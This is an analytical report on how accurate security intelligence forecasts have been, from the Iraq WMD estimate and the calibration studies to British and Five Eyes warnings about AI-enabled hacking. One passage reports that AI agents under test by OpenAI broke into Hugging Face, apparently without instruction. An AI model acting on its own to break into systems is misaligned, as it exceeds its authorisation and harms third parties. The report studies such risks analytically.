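On 9 September 2002, a senator on the Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate within three weeks, a job that usually takes months. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) include a long dissent from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The bureau believed Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not think the evidence showed a full programme, and it refused to guess when Iraq might have a bomb. It also noted that the Iraqis had been unusually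 careless about secrecy when buying the aluminium tubes.

The Department of Energy agreed with the State Department about the tubes, but it also agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission considered the department's other evidence for this flimsy. One of the department's analysts said the department had not wanted, before the war, to deny that Iraq was rebuilding. The "most agencies" cited in the estimate therefore disagreed among themselves about the main evidence. No agency formally disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, though the Air Force doubted that Iraq's drones were meant to spread them.

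### How the caveats disappeared

The government published an unclassified paper on 4 October, three days after the classified estimate, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), contains nearly the same judgments as the estimate, in firmer language.

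| Classified key judgments | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of Iraq's efforts |
| Iraq will probably have a nuclear weapon this decade if left unchecked, with a pointer to the State Department's dissent | The same forecast without the pointer |

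The change in the second row is the most serious, because analysts were inferring what they could not see in the classified sentence, and the public one presented the hidden weapons as fact.

Part of the explanation is that the White House had asked for a public paper in May, before there was a classified estimate to summarise. Officials worked on the two documents separately, and phrases such as "we assess" were lost when they tried to make them match.

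Readers with security clearance could also miss the caveats. The analysts admitted on page 13 of the estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 war, but by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it. On page 24, they described reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but the State Department's view that those claims were "highly dubious" was in an annex on page 84. President Bush repeated the African claim in January 2003, citing the British government. The American reports of a deal with Niger turned out to be based on forged documents.

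The analysts leaned towards the worst case because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and they did not tell their readers this either. A CIA paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda did describe its approach as aggressive. A worst-case estimate was sensible for a general ordering protective suits, but members of Congress were deciding whether to authorise a war and needed to know how likely Iraq was to have the weapons. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, later acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force with accurate information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

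### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, drawing on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the group of senior officials that approves British intelligence assessments. The main British inquiry into this intelligence, the Butler Review, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* in 2004. Its five members, senior public figures led by Lord Butler, compared the JIC's assessments with the reports behind them, including those that the agencies had rejected.

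The Iraq Inquiry, a later investigation under Sir John Chilcot, quoted Butler's findings that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes, so most of the reports were inferential. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) had warned ministers about these limits. In a passage that Disarmament Diplomacy reproduces, Butler called it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the warnings clear enough. He thought the dossier's judgments went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, but not beyond them.

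The dossier included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. Readers could not tell whether this meant long-range missiles or battlefield shells, a difference that mattered greatly to people outside Iraq. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Butler criticised the prominence of the claim.

In 2016, the Iraq Inquiry concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also agreed with Butler that combining an intelligence assessment with the case for a policy had been a mistake. Assessors try to claim no more than the evidence supports, while ministers choose their words to persuade. The two inquiries were not entirely independent, since Chilcot, who chaired the Iraq Inquiry, had been a member of Butler's committee.

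### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons soon after that year's war. It found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. As far as the group could tell, the tubes were for rockets, though it was puzzled that Iraq had demanded such precise specifications. It attributed this partly to engineers fearing their superiors and wanting to look effective. There were no mobile biological factories, and two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as probable factories in May 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

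The agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range that the UN allowed. Their errors about Iraq's other weapons were partly excusable. Saddam had destroyed those weapons because he wanted an end to sanctions, but he also obstructed the inspectors and left his enemies guessing because he wanted to look strong. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of these decisions. The WMD Commission therefore thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept its weapons, but it blamed the analysts for turning that suspicion into a presumption and for hiding how little evidence they had.

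### Assumptions built on assumptions

The analysts estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. They based the quantity largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its production capacity. They inferred the recent growth mainly from photographs of ammunition depots, which they thought showed chemical weapons being moved. But the United States had more than doubled its photography of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know the size of that increase. Some of the activity that appeared new may have been going on earlier without being photographed.

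One senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. They then received reports about biological weapons from Curveball, a fabricator. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too, and so became more confident that it had them.

The WMD Commission called this "layering", meaning that analysts built one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The Senate Intelligence Committee had used the same term in its 2004 report, whose conclusions OnTheIssues reproduces. Some invented figures show how much can go missing. Suppose there was a 70% chance that the movements at the depots involved chemical weapons. If they did, there was a 70% chance that the weapons were new, and if they were new, a 70% chance that they amounted to hundreds of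 tonnes. The chance that all three were true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Each step is "likely" on the British probability yardstick, but the conclusion is "unlikely". An analyst who assumes each step is true before considering the next will report the conclusion as "likely".

The Senate committee also described a "group think" so strong that the agencies did not use their formal procedures for challenging assumptions, according to a summary by the Iraq Inquiry. In Britain, the Butler Review found that over-reaction to previous errors had influenced some JIC assessments. It saw a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom. In a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, it also found that some assessments in the 1990s had already leaned towards the worst case, with a "propensity to disbelieve" Iraq.

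### Did politicians press the analysts?

The WMD Commission found no case in which an analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure. Every analyst it asked denied having done so, and the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had reached the same conclusion. The timing partly supports this conclusion. The agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, while Bill Clinton was president, and the CIA formed its view of the tubes soon after the discovery of March 2001. Neither judgment can have been a response to the public campaign for war in 2002.

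However, the analysts were testifying about their own motives, and people can adjust to what their superiors want without noticing. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre told the WMD Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. After the war, two analysts there who pressed for corrections had to leave. The problem extended beyond Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical directorate.

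The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the presidential inquiry, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) still thought it impossible to say whether the White House had pushed too hard. The inquiry's mandate had not covered how policymakers used the intelligence.

British investigators had a similar difficulty. Butler found no deliberate distortion. According to a British Academy essay, Lord Hutton, a judge who had investigated the death of a government weapons expert, thought the prime minister's staff, who had suggested wording for the dossier, might have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett. The Independent reported that Scarlett had asked to be responsible for the dossier.

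This evidence makes it hard to argue that politicians dictated the main judgments, which the analysts defended even after the war had begun. The case for political influence is stronger for the public documents, especially the British dossier. There was also an indirect influence, which did not require anyone to pressure the analysts. The prospect of war led them to assume the worst, and their estimate then helped make the case for war.

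### New rules for analysts

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004. In 2007, the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all American intelligence analysis, and it revised the directive in 2015. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of craft, which require analysts to:

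- describe the quality and credibility of their sources (the 2002 estimate had called Curveball "credible" when analysts meant only that his story was technically plausible);
- express and explain the uncertainty in their judgments;
- distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments;
- analyse alternatives, such as rockets;
- address what matters to the reader and explain the implications;
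- argue clearly and logically;
- explain whether and why a judgment has changed, as the one on biological weapons did between 1999 and 2002;
- make the most accurate judgments that the information allows;
- use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An ombudsman hears complaints about bias and political interference.

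Other American changes were more specific to Iraq. The agency that collected a report must now check the reliability of its source before a national estimate relies on it, and the officers who handle spies take part in drafting from the start. The WMD Commission also wanted official groups with a licence to be "troublesome". Drawing a lesson from 1976, when Team B had only taken a harder line, it wrote that such groups should argue against the prevailing view in either direction. It regarded them as an incomplete solution, because analysts also need to test other explanations while weighing each piece of evidence.

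The British government responded to the Butler Review by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, whose common standards now govern assessments across departments. The review called for assessments to be challenged routinely as well as in occasional formal exercises. Davis and Persbo (2004), in *After the Butler Report*, proposed devil's-advocate groups for this purpose. The review also recommended that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) be someone with experience of dealing with ministers at a very senior level and "demonstrably beyond influence", which probably meant an official with no prospect of further promotion.

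These rules apply only to the people who write assessments. Ministers and presidents can still leave out the caveats when they speak in public, and an analyst who notices can complain only inside the government unless willing to disclose secrets.

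## Measured accuracy and influence of security advisers

The missile gap, Team B and Iraq became famous because the assessments were wrong, so they cannot show how often security advisers make mistakes. Measuring that requires a large number of judgements, including unremarkable ones. Two studies on this scale reached opposite results. In one, officers and civilian officials surveyed at staff colleges were far too confident. In the other, Canadian intelligence analysts writing for their government were accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

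### Scoring a probability

Suppose an official says there is a 90% chance that a foreign army will stay in its barracks, and the army marches. She may have judged badly or been unlucky. But if she has given a 90% chance to a hundred statements, she is well calibrated if about ninety of them are true, overconfident if far fewer are, and underconfident if nearly all are.

The Brier score measures such errors, with lower scores being better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An official who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the statement is true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is false. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by answering 50%.

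Each of the three officials in the table gave a 90% chance to a hundred statements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the figure of 57 among real officials. The other two figures are invented.

| Official | Statements that were true | Average Brier score | Score if she had stated the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Overconfident | 57 | 0.354 | 0.245 |
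| Underconfident | 99 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

The overconfident official would have done better to say that she had no idea. The underconfident one loses little by her caution.

A good analyst has to discriminate as well as be calibrated, giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. If half the statements in a survey are true, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which ones are true.

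### Officials at four staff colleges

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. Nearly three-quarters were serving members of the armed forces, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

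Statements that the officials thought 95% likely were true 62% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out this knowledge. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the participants would have beaten their own score by answering 50% to everything.

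Some officials answered in the American intelligence agencies' vocabulary instead of percentages, but this made little difference. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

To test whether the errors leaned towards false alarms, Friedman gave some participants a question and others its opposite. For example, one group judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and another judged the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so the officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were shown.

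Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to threat inflation. That is plausible, although he measured a bias towards agreement rather than fear. The same officials would presumably have been too ready to believe that some country was harmless if he had asked about that instead. The bias becomes alarmist because people in security agencies spend so much of their time considering whether something is a threat. A minister could check for it by asking one adviser how likely it is that a new AI model can help to build a weapon, and another how likely it is that the model can't. If the answers add up to much more than 100%, at least one is too high.

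Friedman also tested a brief training exercise in which 689 randomly chosen participants spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been before they took the survey. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not seen the material. Almost all of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. This is impressive for such brief training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answers 50% to everything. Each person took only one survey, so the study cannot show whether the lesson lasted.

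The study's main weakness is that answering a survey is different from making a real decision. Participants had little reason to work hard at their answers, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. The questions were also mostly about current facts, but some were forecasts, and the officials were if anything more overconfident about those.

### Forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports

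In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined forecasts that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had made as part of their jobs. The forecasts came from reports on the Middle East and Africa written between 2005 and 2011. Internal drafts included numerical probabilities for most forecasts, but the finished reports did not. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

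Of 1,514 forecasts by the analysts, 94% fell on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. If one event that happened and one that did not were picked at random, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

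The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

The analysts' success does not seem to be explained by easy questions. Some may have been easy: one published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries do not start a war in any given six months. But people are usually overconfident on hard questions, and these analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that experts had rated harder. Mandel and Barnes later repeated the exercise with a larger set, including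 2,013 forecasts clear enough to score, in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They again found underconfidence, and no support for easy topics as the explanation.

This only partly answers the objection. The 2014 study compared forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but did not separate predictions of change from predictions of no change. An analyst can build an excellent record by correctly predicting that rulers will stay in office and enemies will remain enemies, but ministers most need to hear about the exceptions.

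### Why the two results differ

The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions. They consulted colleagues and other officials, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Friedman's participants answered survey questions quickly and alone, on whatever subjects he chose. Given these differences, it would be surprising if the two groups had done equally well.

The choice of questions may matter as much as the review. A survey writer can include, even unintentionally, statements that many people get wrong. An analyst has some freedom to choose what to forecast and can avoid committing herself on questions she cannot judge. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so this difference could explain much of the gap.

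Mandel and Barnes put more weight on accountability. Their analysts had to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and readers, and they were more cautious when the subject was important to policymakers. Fear of being wrong seems to have made people in this office hedge, so it does not always make advisers more alarmist. Hedging can still overstate a danger, because an analyst who is nervous about saying 2% may write 10%.

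Review by colleagues does not guarantee accuracy. The 2002 estimate on Iraq went through several agencies and was still wrong. Friedman mentions two studies of American intelligence products that are less encouraging than the Canadian one. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts on various subjects and found them poorly calibrated overall, overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others. Friedman also cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which groups were just as prone to hawkish biases as individuals. Neither putting one person in charge nor making the group more diverse helped much.

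Neither of the two large studies varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. This is a problem for anyone using the advice, because the two studies can imply opposite corrections. Suppose a minister reads that there is a 25% chance of an attack. If the report came from the Canadian office, Mandel and Barnes's correction would lower the figure to 10%. Friedman advises people who think something is unlikely to treat the probability as closer to 40% than to 10%, so his correction would probably raise it.

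The minister could choose between these corrections if she knew her own agency's record. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy their adjustment without first studying their own forecasts. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. American agencies have traditionally resisted doing so because they feared the results would expose analysts to excessive criticism. That worry is understandable, although the Canadian results reflected well on the analysts.

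### What diplomats and defence officials tell presidents

Advice also has to reach a decision-maker, and different departments supply different kinds of information. *Informing the Leader* (2022), by Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers University, examines memos to American presidents and records of meetings they attended during 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's. Schub trained a computer program to sort the advice into military matters, such as the location of an enemy's forces, and political ones, such as the enemy leader's support at home. He also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "approximately".

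State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, for example, defence officials compared the advantages of airstrikes and of mining North Korean harbours, while State Department officials considered how the Soviet Union would react and whether North Korea would respond to diplomacy. State Department officials also sounded less certain, with 5.6% of their words expressing uncertainty, against 5.0% for the other agencies.

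Schub attributes most of the difference in expressed uncertainty to the subject matter, though he also found a little evidence that diplomats are cautious by temperament or training. Advisers from every department expressed more uncertainty about politics, because it is easier to photograph an army than to find out whether a government would keep fighting. The gap in wording is small, and counting words is a crude way to measure doubt. Still, a president who hears both kinds of advice may give too much weight to the adviser who sounds surer. Advice on AI could easily have the same effect, because testers can count a model's successes, while anyone judging a foreign government's intent has to guess.

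Schub also tested an old idea in political science, that officials recommend whatever suits their department. He compared the positions of civilian leaders at the Defense Department and the State Department in each crisis. The Defense Department's civilians favoured the more aggressive policy in 30% of crises, and the State Department's did in 25%. In the rest, the two groups did not really differ. He left out serving officers, so this result does not show whether generals are more hawkish than civilians.

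### Hawks in the room

An adviser's own views might predict what they will recommend, even if their department does not. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Schub and one other colleague, 2024) analysed the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988.

The researchers could not ask 1,134 Cold War officials, many of them dead, how hawkish they were. Instead, they used an older survey of people in American foreign policy, which included questions about matters such as using force to contain communism, and worked out how the answers varied with respondents' backgrounds, including political party, education and military service. They then collected the same biographical facts about everyone who spoke in the meetings and used them to predict each person's hawkishness. This method avoided the circular reasoning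 of labelling someone a hawk because he had recommended an attack.

Advisers predicted to be hawkish did give more hawkish advice. An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one at the 20th. Hawks also talked more about threats and violence, while doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. The presidents' consultations with them were more than a formality. In a sample of closely read meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement.

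These differences seem to have affected policy. The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from verbal threats to the use of force. Conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks took up more of the discussion, even after Jost and colleagues controlled for the president's own disposition. That control matters because a hawkish president might appoint hawkish advisers and then do what he had always intended. A dangerous situation might also bring more generals into the room and make a forceful response more likely, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

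By the researchers' estimates, chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state. The scores are only indirect evidence about officers, because they are predicted from the survey answers of people with similar careers. Scores also varied widely among people who had held the same job. Among secretaries of state, Alexander Haig scored as far more hawkish than Cyrus Vance. A leader who wants a balanced discussion therefore cannot get one simply by inviting both departments, because the balance depends on whom they send.

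The researchers measured what advisers said and what presidents decided, not whether the advice was accurate, so a hawk who recommends force may have read the situation correctly. The danger is that influence may have little to do with accuracy. In *Armies and Influence*, Jost and Kertzer find that the public defers more to elites with military backgrounds, even on non-military issues. If this extends to AI, a general's warning about a new model could carry more weight than his knowledge of the technology justifies.

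### What carries over to AI

These studies were about geopolitics, and the case for applying them to AI is stronger for some findings than for others. Friedman found overconfidence in every group he surveyed and on nearly every subject, so officials' quick impressions of AI are probably overconfident too. It is less clear that the Canadian analysts' success would carry over, because they had experience of their regions and made hundreds of forecasts about familiar kinds of event. Weather forecasters, who are known for being well calibrated, find out the next day whether it rained, but an official who advises on whether an AI system might escape human control could go a whole career without learning whether his estimates were accurate.

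Surveys of security officials' opinions about AI could not fill this gap on their own. If most officials said a catastrophe was likely, a government would know what its advisers believed, but not how often people with such beliefs turn out to be right.

Many warnings about AI are too vague or too conditional to score. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements and excluded well over half of them. Some explained past events, and others were conditional or relied on words like "could" and "might". An adviser who wrote only conditional or "could" and "might" judgements would never have appeared in the results as overconfident or underconfident. In about a fifth of the forecasts that had numbers, the outcome was too unclear to count as a definite hit or miss.

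Agencies could test their advisers now instead of waiting years, because Friedman's participants showed much the same biases about current facts as about the future. An agency could ask its advisers to estimate things somebody already knows, such as how many tasks a particular model completed in a test or how many companies had repaired a certain flaw by a certain date. Friedman took about twenty minutes per group to process the answers and prepare individual feedback.

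Such a quiz would expose officials who are generally overconfident, but it would reveal much less about their estimates of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% can decide whether a precaution is worth taking. The lowest probability above zero on the Canadian analysts' scale was 10%, so even their good record does not show that they could distinguish 1% from 0.1%. If an agency gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and that figure is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency would therefore need roughly 300 such forecasts, with no disasters, before it had good reason to think that 1% was too high.

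## Official warnings about AI-enabled hacking, 2023 to 2026

British forecasts about hacking are among the few official warnings about AI that are specific enough to check against events. Between October 2023 and May 2025, the government and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published three sets of forecasts using the terms of the probability yardstick, and enough time has passed to check some of them. On the whole they were moderate, and their clearest error was to underestimate how soon AI could carry out an attack by itself. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of five countries issued a far more urgent warning, but they gave no probability, which makes its accuracy harder to judge.

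### Three British assessments

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* came out in October 2023, shortly before an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Officials based it on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion, and left out military uses. They expected generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, mostly to amplify existing risks by 2025 rather than create new ones. They thought criminals would have more success with scams and voice cloning than with new kinds of malicious software. They also warned that disproportionate public anxiety could prevent some of the technology's benefits.

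The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, divided attackers into highly capable states, skilled groups such as organised criminals, and novices. It estimated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack over the next two years. Novices were expected to gain most in phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files) and nothing in lateral movement (spreading from the first hacked computer to others on the same network). The NCSC assumed no major breakthrough in AI during those two years and said this assumption needed regular review.

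By May 2025, the NCSC was paying more attention to software flaws. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find these flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. But it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", because skilled people would still be needed.

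Neither of the centre's published assessments includes a confidence rating for its judgements, so readers cannot tell whether "unlikely" was based on good intelligence about attackers' activity or on an educated guess about how the technology would develop.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table covers six of the predictions. The third column records whether events so far put the forecast on the right side of 50%.

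| Prediction | Chance given | Right side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: generative AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Yes |
| 2023: open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Yes |
| 2024: attackers will make "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Probably |
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain (95% or more) | Too vague to score |
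| 2025: the most significant development by 2027 will be AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Highly likely (80–90%) | Probably, so far |
| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will exist by 2027 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Probably not |

The open-source forecast is the easiest to check. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a trade-press report from June 2026, puts open-source models about six to eight months behind the largest AI companies' models throughout the period.

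The best public evidence on the forecasts about automation and advanced uses comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that none completed its full simulated attack on a company network until April 2026. This evidence is indirect, because a state might have had a better system of its own and kept it secret. The NCSC also never defined "more advanced uses".

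The analysts were most confident in the forecast that nobody can check. They suggested testing it by treating growth in the number, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had harnessed AI. However, attacks can also grow because there are more criminals or more poorly protected computers, and the test can't distinguish these causes from AI.

The available figures do not reliably measure AI-enabled attacks. IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* cites a government survey in which about 612,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025/26, but that figure does not separate out the attacks that involved AI. The article also repeats a claim by security firms that AI-powered attacks rose by 340% in 2026. Those firms sell protection against such attacks and, like the intelligence agencies, have trouble recognising code that a model helped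 to write.

The same article includes a more concrete case, though at third hand. Researchers at Gambit Security said that one attacker had used two commercial AI tools to break into nine Mexican government bodies and automate much of the work. In 2023, the UK government had said that AI would almost certainly let less sophisticated attackers do things they could not do before. The Mexican case fits that prediction if the attacker was unskilled, which the article does not establish.

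The NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated "advanced" attacks were unlikely looks wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently without anyone telling them to. The NCSC's analysts could reply that they meant attacks by criminals and states, that this attack was not "advanced", or that an "unlikely" event can still happen.

The overall score depends heavily on whether the July attack counts. Using the midpoint of each range, the five forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.143 if it does. If it does not, and no other such attack happens before the deadline, the average falls to 0.063. The Canadian intelligence analysts scored 0.074. Five forecasts are too few to show whether British officials forecast well.

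Officials who prefer to overrate a danger should have given fully automated attacks a high probability, but these officials did not, and they appear to have been wrong. The most likely explanation is that AI improved faster than they had assumed. They had some reason to expect rapid improvement, since progress since 2020 had, according to the 2023 paper, greatly outpaced experts' expectations.

Several other predictions could hardly have failed. In 2023, officials thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. In 2025, the NCSC wrote that "technical surprise is likely", so a surprise would confirm that prediction even if it proved the rest of the assessment wrong. The NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lagged behind or stayed the same. If the systems turn out to be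 safe, analysts can attribute that to improved defences.

### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint call to action. Six officials signed it:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre;
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security;
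- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Richard Horne, chief executive of the British NCSC;
- David Imbordino, who directs cyber security at the US National Security Agency (NSA);
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* have the same wording, apart from spelling. The agencies anticipated that frontier models would "exceed current industry expectations" and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

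The agencies did not say whose expectations they meant, or exactly what would happen within those months. Hackers might have much better tools by then, or the balance between attackers and defenders might have changed. Near the end, the agencies used the same contrast to make a much weaker claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". That would be true even if the new models helped defenders more than attackers.

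The official text does not name a model or a company. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (2026) and the Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* both reported this correctly. CyberScoop wrote that the agencies expected hacking capabilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become broadly available within the year, but neither the examples nor that timeframe appears in the official text. Reporters had reason to think of Anthropic, because the American government had ordered the company earlier that month to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

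The agencies also cited no attack, test result or piece of intelligence as evidence, and the word "anticipated" is not on the probability yardstick. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some officials said in private that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain the urgency. This reason was not in the official text, and readers of Axios could not check it because the officials were anonymous.

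Some readers treated the agencies' signatures as a substitute for evidence. A former intelligence officer wrote in The Cipher Brief that he could not recall the Five Eyes ever issuing a joint public warning before, and that their unanimity was itself a message. The warning does show that five governments were worried enough to issue it. But the agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and share information about threats, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be.

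Thirteen months earlier, Horne's organisation had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. The common standards for British analysts would call for an explanation of what had changed, and the statement contains none. Those standards may not have applied, because the statement was a call to action for company boards rather than an intelligence assessment, but few people who heard about it on the news would have known the difference.

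### What the agencies asked for

The agencies recommended five practical steps, and admitted that none of them was new. They told organisations to:

- limit unnecessary access and connections to the internet;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support;
- tighten control over who can log in to what;
- rehearse the response to an attack before one happens.

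They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws earlier and spot unusual behaviour.

The missing probability matters little for most of this advice, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws. But replacing old systems can be very expensive, so a board would first want to know how much the risk had grown. A government would need that information even more before using the warning to justify restrictions on AI models, which the agencies had not asked for.

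### From "months" to "taking down governments"

Journalists made the warning sound more dramatic and more precise than it was. The forum user highplainsdem (2026) reposted the Guardian's article under its first headline, *AI models that can take down governments and business months away*. The newspaper later softened this, and Basford Canales's version, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, no longer has "take down" in the headline or opening line. By then others had picked up the phrase. The Philippine Times reposted a story from the Russian broadcaster RT as *AI months away from taking down governments*, and the newsletter FutureParty used the headline *Powerful AI Models Could Topple Governments*.

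The agencies were plainly writing for businesses. They referred to market confidence, customers and investors, and the worst outcome they described was "major operational and financial crises". They did not mention attacks on governments, but Regan (2026) wrote in the CNN report *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that they had warned of attacks that could overwhelm governments' defences.

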